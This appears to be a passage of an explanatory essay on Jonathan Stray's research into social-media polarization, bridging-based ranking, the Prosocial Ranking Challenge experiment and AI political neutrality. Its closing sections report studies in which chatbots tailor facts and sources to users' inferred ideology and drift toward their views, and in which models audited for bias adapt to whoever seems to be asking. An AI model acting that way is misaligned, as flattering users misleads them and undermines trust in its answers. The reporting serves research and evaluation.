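Stray next wrote *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (2023) with Ravi Iyer, the former Meta employee, and Helena Puig Larrauri of Build Up, a peacebuilding organization. The paper starts with how conflicts escalate. People with few ties to the other side have little to counter stereotypes of it. As each side's words and actions grow harsher, the other comes to expect the worst and prepares for it, which confirms the first side's fears. A dispute about one threat turns into resistance to an immoral enemy, and leadership passes from conciliators to militants. Violence comes late in this cycle, so a platform that responds only to violence does so after most of the escalation has happened.

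The three authors doubt that filter bubbles are driving the cycle. Social media broadens most users' information diets, and the divisions on platforms generally predate the platforms. People watch no more extreme material on YouTube than they find elsewhere on the web. Some studies have found that YouTube leads viewers to ever more extreme videos, but they used bots that, unlike people, clicked at random.

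They put more weight on what platforms reward. The leaked documents showed that publishers and politicians had complained that Facebook's emphasis on comments and reshares favoured divisive posts. Ben Sasse, then a US senator, wrote that several celebrities had tried to stop provoking outrage but resumed when their numbers plummeted. When Facebook removed predicted comments and shares from its ranking of political posts, angry reactions to them fell by more than half, while visits to the platform fell by only 0.18%.

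Platforms also let a few people reach a crowd of strangers at almost no cost. In Myanmar in 2014, a false rumour on Facebook about a rape led a mob to gather outside a teashop, and two people died in the clashes that followed. People who quit Facebook are still exposed to its effects. In South Sudan, peacebuilders found that hate speech posted on Facebook reached front-line fighters who had no internet access.

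Companies have mostly responded with moderation, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay considers necessary when violence is at its peak but inadequate before then. Speech that prepares people for violence often expresses fear instead of hatred. A true report of a crime can make one group afraid of another, but it breaks no rule and people may need it to stay safe. Moderation software also makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, so it will treat one side worse when the parties to a conflict speak different languages. Removing people can deepen their grievances, whereas mediators try to make everyone feel heard.

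### Bridging and other design changes

The recommendation with the most evidence is to give comments, shares and similar signals less weight where they reward divisive material. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri also recommend asking users for feedback that separates attention from approval, for example through an "informative" button, and making new accounts earn trust before they can reach large audiences. WhatsApp greatly reduced the spread of inflammatory rumours by limiting how many groups a user could forward a message to at once.

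These changes remove rewards for destructive conflict, whereas bridging rewards content that people on opposing sides both value, or that has qualities thought to improve relations between them. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, who developed the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Bridging Systems*, credit Stray for the aim of transforming conflict without removing it. In theory, bridging works partly by changing what people write. If politicians' posts spread widely only when both sides value them, politicians who insult one side will reach fewer people.

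The best-known example is Community Notes, in which Twitter users write and rate notes on misleading tweets. Its algorithm separates a note's general quality from its appeal to one side. In simplified form,

rating = note's quality + (rater's leaning × note's slant)

The software estimates these numbers from the pattern of ratings. In a made-up example, left-leaning raters have a leaning of −1, right-leaning raters have +1, and 90% of raters lean right.

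| Note | Quality | Slant | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.68 |

Note A has the higher average rating because most raters share its slant, but Note B is higher in quality. Twitter would show Note B if its score were high enough.

Platforms could also show people carefully designed messages. The Strengthening Democracy Challenge tested 25 online activities, each under eight minutes long, and 23 improved attitudes between Democrats and Republicans. The most effective at reducing animosity introduced participants to sympathetic people from the other party or stressed an identity that both parties shared. Finally, platforms could support human mediators. The authors thought software could not yet do this work. In Build Up's project The Commons, facilitators found Americans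 who were posting polarizing views and talked with them by text, without trying to change their opinions.

Platforms would need conflict metrics to learn which changes work. They had mostly counted rule violations, misinformation or angry reactions, which cannot distinguish constructive conflict from destructive conflict. The essay recommends combining these counts with surveys on topics such as partisan animosity and support for political violence, and choosing public metrics that outsiders agree to. It also advises against having a model optimize strongly for an imperfect metric, which is more cautious than Stray's 2021 suggestion.

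### The 2020 election experiments

In July 2023, a team of academics and Meta researchers published *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), with results that seemed to weaken the case against feeds. The team studied 23,377 American users around the 2020 presidential election. For three months, Facebook showed a random half of them fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 36.2% of what those users saw, compared with 53.7% for the other participants.

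Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. None of 272 comparisons within subgroups showed a significant effect. Meta could not block publication, and the academics controlled the analysis. Reason's *Do Social Media Algorithms Polarize Us?* (2023) concluded "Maybe Not", and Nick Clegg of Meta presented the research similarly.

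The final version of the Knight essay replies that these studies measured short-term effects on average individuals, whereas escalation takes years, changes what publishers and politicians produce, and often targets vulnerable people. The May 2023 draft had already stressed long-term effects across the whole information system, so this reply was not just an after-the-fact excuse.

The point about producers is the most convincing. Facebook altered the feeds of only about 11,700 people, which gave politicians and publishers no reason to change their style. As with Facebook's 2018 well-being survey, comparing the two groups would miss any harm from posts that both could see. The feeds also stayed almost as hostile as before, with uncivil posts falling from 3.15% of views to 2.81%, or about one fewer a day. The experiment therefore mainly tested filter bubbles and provided little evidence about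 rewards for divisive speech.

The point about time is also sound, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of years of use. But the same point weakens the essay's argument against filter bubbles, which cites the same null result. Years inside a bubble might do harm that three months of a more varied feed cannot undo. The argument about vulnerable people has less support. The subgroup tests found no sign of such people, although they did not single out people prone to violence, who would be too rare in such a sample.

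The reply therefore refutes the claim that the experiments cleared social media of blame, but it does not establish that feeds have made societies more hostile. Evidence from Facebook and its publishers shows that divisive posts spread further, and laboratory studies show that they can worsen attitudes, but nobody had measured the whole chain of effects in one society. Doing so would require changing the feeds of entire communities. Farrell (2024), in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy*, likewise argues that engagement algorithms are not solely to blame. An experiment on individuals can still test whether a less divisive feed changes its readers, as Stray later did in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). Tech Policy Press also reported on an experiment in which changing only the ranking shifted polarization.

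### Silenced minorities and the right to intervene

Stray had warned in his 2020 paper that a polarization score might fall because a minority had been silenced, so a lower score is not always good news. For example, members of a majority party might rate their own side 80 and the minority's party 30, partly because they resent posts accusing the police of racism. If the platform hides those posts, their rating of the minority's party may rise to 45 and the gap may shrink from 50 to 35, the same numbers that an honest reconciliation could produce.

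Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, made a related objection to Ovadya's early proposal for bridging. Clyde feared that a system rewarding agreement would soften or silence dissent, and asked whether climate campaigners should have to tone down alarming news. In the model behind Community Notes, an accurate post that one side resents is like note A, so bridging would not promote it.

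Stray argues that peace has to be just, because a conflict will return if its causes remain. That is a good reason to reject silence as a goal, but a platform also needs a way to detect silence. The essay points to the eight outcomes used in the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which include social distrust and support for undemocratic candidates. None of them measures whether a group can still get its complaints heard. A platform could at least report results separately for each group and track how widely posts about its grievances spread, though someone would have to decide which posts count.

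That raises the question of who has the right to decide. Hendrix told Stray that critics would call his plan an "algorithmic nanny state". Stray replied that free expression matters but has to be balanced against other values, such as a working democracy, and that education and public health also try to influence people. The comparison is imperfect, because voters can replace the officials who run schools and health agencies but have no such power over Facebook. Stray says that "we" should specify what algorithms do, but acknowledges the problem of "who's the 'we'?" He accepts that a few executives and engineers should not make these choices.

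The 2023 essay leaves the decision to "global society", which has no procedure for making it. Some of the essay's proposals need less permission than others. If a company gives posts extra reach when they provoke angry replies, ending that practice only removes an advantage the company created. Ranking posts by how the company predicts they will change a voter's feelings about the other party needs more permission, because the company would be taking on a power that nobody has given it.

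## Testing new feeds and turning to chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Stray's next project changed people's feeds without the platforms' help, using software that users were asked to install. In January 2024 he and colleagues launched the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a contest with $60,000 in prizes for ranking algorithms. They call content "prosocial" if it is informative or constructive, or if it bridges divides. Twenty-one teams entered and academic judges picked eight finalists, according to the project's newsletter. The researchers tested three of the contest's algorithms and two methods they chose themselves on real users, and posted the results in March 2026.

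### How the extension changed a feed

When a participant opened Facebook, Reddit or X (formerly Twitter) in the Chrome browser, an extension held back the first posts the platform sent, usually 30 to 50. It passed their text to the researchers' server, which could reorder the posts, delete some or add others before the participant saw them. Advertisements stayed in place. The control group kept the platform's own order, but their posts also went through the server, so a slower feed could not explain any difference between the groups.

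The researchers' own two methods use Perspective, software from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for various qualities. Jigsaw helped to pay for testing them. *Uprank Bridging* orders posts and comments by their average score for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracts points for bad qualities:

score = B − ½P − ½T

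where B is the average of the six good qualities, P averages measures of manipulative or divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and moral outrage, and T averages toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Suppose a well-argued but angry post has B = 0.6, P = 0.5 and T = 0.3, and a quiet personal story has B = 0.4, P = 0.1 and T = 0.1. The first method puts the angry post on top, by 0.6 to 0.4. The second puts the story on top, by 0.30 to 0.20.

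The contest supplied the other three:

- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that cut across party lines, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both an average Republican and an average Democrat to value. The team did not systematically check the model's guesses against real readers.
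- *Add News* inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the person has already seen, up to 15% of the feed.

### Who took part and what the team compared

Recruitment cost over $400,000. More than 250,000 people started a screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and the analysis covers the 9,386 who completed a first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. The extension assigned people at random, a seventh to each method and two sevenths to the control group. It did not change any feed for at least two weeks after sign-up, so the new rankings can't have caused anyone to quit in the first week.

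The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around a US presidential election. Participants answered further surveys just before the vote and just before the January inauguration. Three of the methods started only in October, so by the last survey people had spent three to four months with a new feed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, publicly registered the plan before the changes began and listed ten primary outcomes. The main analysis, also planned in advance, pools all five methods to test whether such changes reduce polarization at all. It compares how polarization changed over time in the control group and the other groups. For example, if the average gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party rose from 40 to 42 points in the control group and from 40 to 40.5 in the other groups, the estimated effect would be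 −1.5 points.

### What changed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports that the new feeds lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties fell by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States for four decades, so the fall equals two and a half years of growth.

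Participants warmed to the other party and cooled toward their own by similar amounts, though neither shift was statistically significant on its own. Their general trust in other people rose a little. The team detected no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. An index of people's experiences on the platforms, such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world, worsened by 0.038 standard deviations.

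In the table, the first two columns of results are in standard deviations, and asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Polarization | User experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
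| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

Only two methods significantly reduced polarization on their own. One was *Add News*, which its designers had meant to increase knowledge of the news, but it had no detectable effect on that. It also gave people the worst experience. The other, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, has the better record because it reduced polarization nearly as much with no detectable harm to users.

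The experiment also let Stray test whether a new ranking can shift a measure as broad as well-being. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, precise enough to make an improvement of more than about 0.035 unlikely. But none of the five methods had well-being as its main target.

### Did engagement really hold up?

The paper's title describes reducing polarization "without sacrificing engagement". Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray argues from this that companies have not already found the best trade-off between profit and the public good.

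The published gain of 0.32 minutes on X appears to mistakenly cover only the two Perspective methods instead of all five. The published pooled figures for all three platforms match, to within 0.001 minutes, a row in the supplement that includes only those two methods. The simple average of the five methods' effects on X is +0.13 minutes, and one method reduced time there by half a minute. If the published figure is a mistake, the gain for all five methods is smaller than reported.

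Total time across the three platforms, the preregistered measure, fell by 0.19 minutes a day, about 2%, which is not significant at the 5% level. The extension also couldn't measure phone use, so a person who moved from laptop to phone would look like someone using Facebook less. Stray's narrower point, that a platform's own ranking doesn't always keep people there longest, still seems to hold, because three methods significantly changed time on X and two of them increased it.

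### How much weight the polarization result can bear

With ten outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 40% if the outcomes were independent. A simple correction would divide the threshold by ten, to 0.005. Neither the paper nor its supplement corrects for testing multiple outcomes. The published estimates and standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.02 for polarization, which would not meet the stricter threshold, and about 0.002 for worse user experience, which would. The evidence for the 1.5-point fall is weaker still, with a 95% range from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1.

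Four of the five methods were meant to reduce polarization, and all five estimates are in the same direction, which supports the result. But this agreement is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be, because every method shares one control group. If that group happened to become more polarized, all five methods would look effective.

The team had planned for about 1,500 people per method, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The largest effect it found was less than 0.05 standard deviations, so the team can't tell which method works best or conclude that the other three don't work.

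Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that the new feeds affected who answered, which supports the comparison between groups. But the sample was not typical, since it consisted of desktop users and 62% leaned Democratic. The party imbalance probably matters little, because the estimated effects were similar for Democrats (−0.026) and everyone else (−0.032). Prior use of X may matter more, because the effect was smaller (−0.015) and not statistically significant among people who had not used X before the changes began.

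Two similar experiments make the result more believable. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, also used a browser extension, which let them work without X's permission. They moved polarizing posts down people's feeds for ten days, and the thermometer gap fell by 2.1 points. The earlier Facebook experiment, which had people subscribe to news from the other side, reduced the gap by 0.96 points.

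Meta's 2020 election experiments found no such effect, which Stray thinks is most likely because they tested different algorithms. But the results may not conflict, since the experiment on like-minded sources could have missed an effect four times the size of this one.

### Would a whole platform do better?

Other ways of reducing polarization have larger effects. In their 2025 meta-analysis, *Why depolarization is hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood found an average reduction of 5.4 points, but mostly from single sessions, and questioned whether the effects last or the methods could reach many people. Stray replies in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that a platform can change its ranking for everyone and keep the change, and calls the effects "permanent, and potentially compounding".

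A platform could keep the ranking, but it's unclear whether the effect would last or compound. The analysis gives one average for both later surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew between them. Piccardi and colleagues found at least as large a fall in polarization in ten days as this team found in months, which doesn't suggest compounding, though the algorithms differed. If the effect stays at 1.5 points while the national trend continues, polarization will return to its starting level in two and a half years.

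Stray also expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking, partly because it would reach phones, where most people use social media. To join the study, people had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, so some saw the old feed most of the time. If the effect is proportional to exposure, it would double to 3 points for someone who splits their time evenly between desktop and phone once the ranking covered both. The researchers asked participants what share of their use was on desktops, but the paper doesn't report whether the effect was larger among those with more exposure.

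He also argues that people who become less polarized will share less polarizing material. The size of this added effect depends on how much of one person's change passes to others, which an experiment that changes scattered individuals' feeds can't measure. If each one-point fall produced a further 0.1-point fall through what other people read, an initial fall of 1.5 points would grow to 1.5/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.7 points. If it produced a further 0.5-point fall, the total would be 3 points.

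Stray thinks the change in incentives for politicians, journalists and other creators could matter even more. Facebook's emphasis on comments changed how publishers and parties wrote, and a better formula might too, but they would be writing to score well with the software. The team dropped Perspective's "nuance" score because it mostly tracked the length of a comment, so a platform that ranked by it would have got longer comments. The effect could well be larger across a whole platform, but nobody knows by how much, and badly chosen scores could shrink it.

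Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source recommendation software for Bluesky and other social apps built on the ATProto protocol. Users will be able to pick a prosocial feed or make their own, which avoids the objection that a company is manipulating people for their own good. Relying on users to choose also limits who will benefit, because few people change their settings and those who seek out a calmer feed may need it least. To measure the feeds' effects, the team would have to randomly assign them to people who sign up.

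### Do chatbots make conflict worse?

Stray now applies the distinction between constructive and destructive conflict to AI systems in general. On his home page, he calls it a catastrophic risk that the machines increasingly mediating marriages, business and war might encourage people's worst impulses. He gives three examples: talking to AI makes people surer of their own opinions, chatbots give opposing sides different facts, and models playing out international crises resort to nuclear war 95% of the time. Studies that fit these descriptions measured narrower things than his wording suggests.

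Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a Collective Intelligence Project survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries. The survey found that social media was nearly three times as likely as talking to AI to make people doubt their beliefs. This kind of survey can't show whether chatbots made people more certain or whether people who were already certain were less prone to doubt.

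In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had language models play liberal and conservative users in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology. The chatbots recommended different news sources to each side, expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims, and moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. The study is good evidence of how the chatbots behave, but it had no human users, so it can't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

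The 95% figure matches a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who set three language models against each other in 21 simulated crises. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) explains that the figure counts games in which a model used at least one *tactical* nuclear weapon. Only three games involved strategic nuclear exchanges, according to Uncrowned Armory, so "nuclear war" overstates the result. The same article quotes Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, who objected that the scoring seemed to reward whoever was slightly ahead when nuclear war began. Still, King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that no model chose accommodation or surrender, and that nuclear threats more often provoked escalation than retreat.

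Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports, however, that a *Financial Times* analysis found that every major chatbot nudges users toward more moderate views. The examples justify concern and more research, but they don't establish that AI is making human conflict worse overall.

### A test for political neutrality

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard for chatbots' answers to controversial questions. It borrows from Wikipedia, whose editors aim for articles that all sides accept as fair accounts of their views. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind, because a system trained to have no effect would have to hide good arguments. Sticking to facts isn't enough either, since a writer can mislead by choosing which ones to include.

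His standard is *maximum equal approval*. It first excludes any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Of the remaining answers, the best is the one with the smallest difference in approval between the sides. The first step is needed because an answer that everyone hates equally has no difference in approval, so it could otherwise be chosen.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, with questions adapted from Reddit posts. Participants stated their position on an issue and rated an answer without knowing which model wrote it. The table shows average approval, measured by agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

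| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two-paragraph answer came closest to the standard on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, each side's approval of it was only about 8% lower than its approval of an answer on its own side, though on abortion conservatives' approval was 26% lower. Grok's default answers are as even as the two-paragraph ones, but both sides like them less. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers, rejecting the exercise altogether.

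On every issue, some answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The paper calls this high approval, but 0.60 is closer to neutral than to "agree". The question has also changed since 2025, when Stray insisted on asking whether an answer fairly included a person's view, not whether it was the answer they wanted. "I approve" is closer to the second question. The team's various questions gave strongly correlated ratings, but when people rated fairness, the loss in ratings from balance shrank to 2% or less, so the wording affects how much neutrality appears to lower ratings.

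Fisher, Appel and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. Stray agrees that AI can't be free of values and offers his standard as a default for when people disagree. Someone still has to decide which groups count as sides, and he thinks this may be the hardest part. Disputes about facts are another difficulty. He expects each side to mark down an answer that omits its evidence, which should reward accuracy, but the study used disputes about values, so it didn't test this.

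It also did not test conversations. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. Stray and colleagues partly allowed for this by using equal numbers of questions from each side, but their participants rated single answers to other people's questions. A chatbot could score well on that test and still come to agree with each user after a few more messages, as ChatGPT and Grok did in *AI Pandering*.
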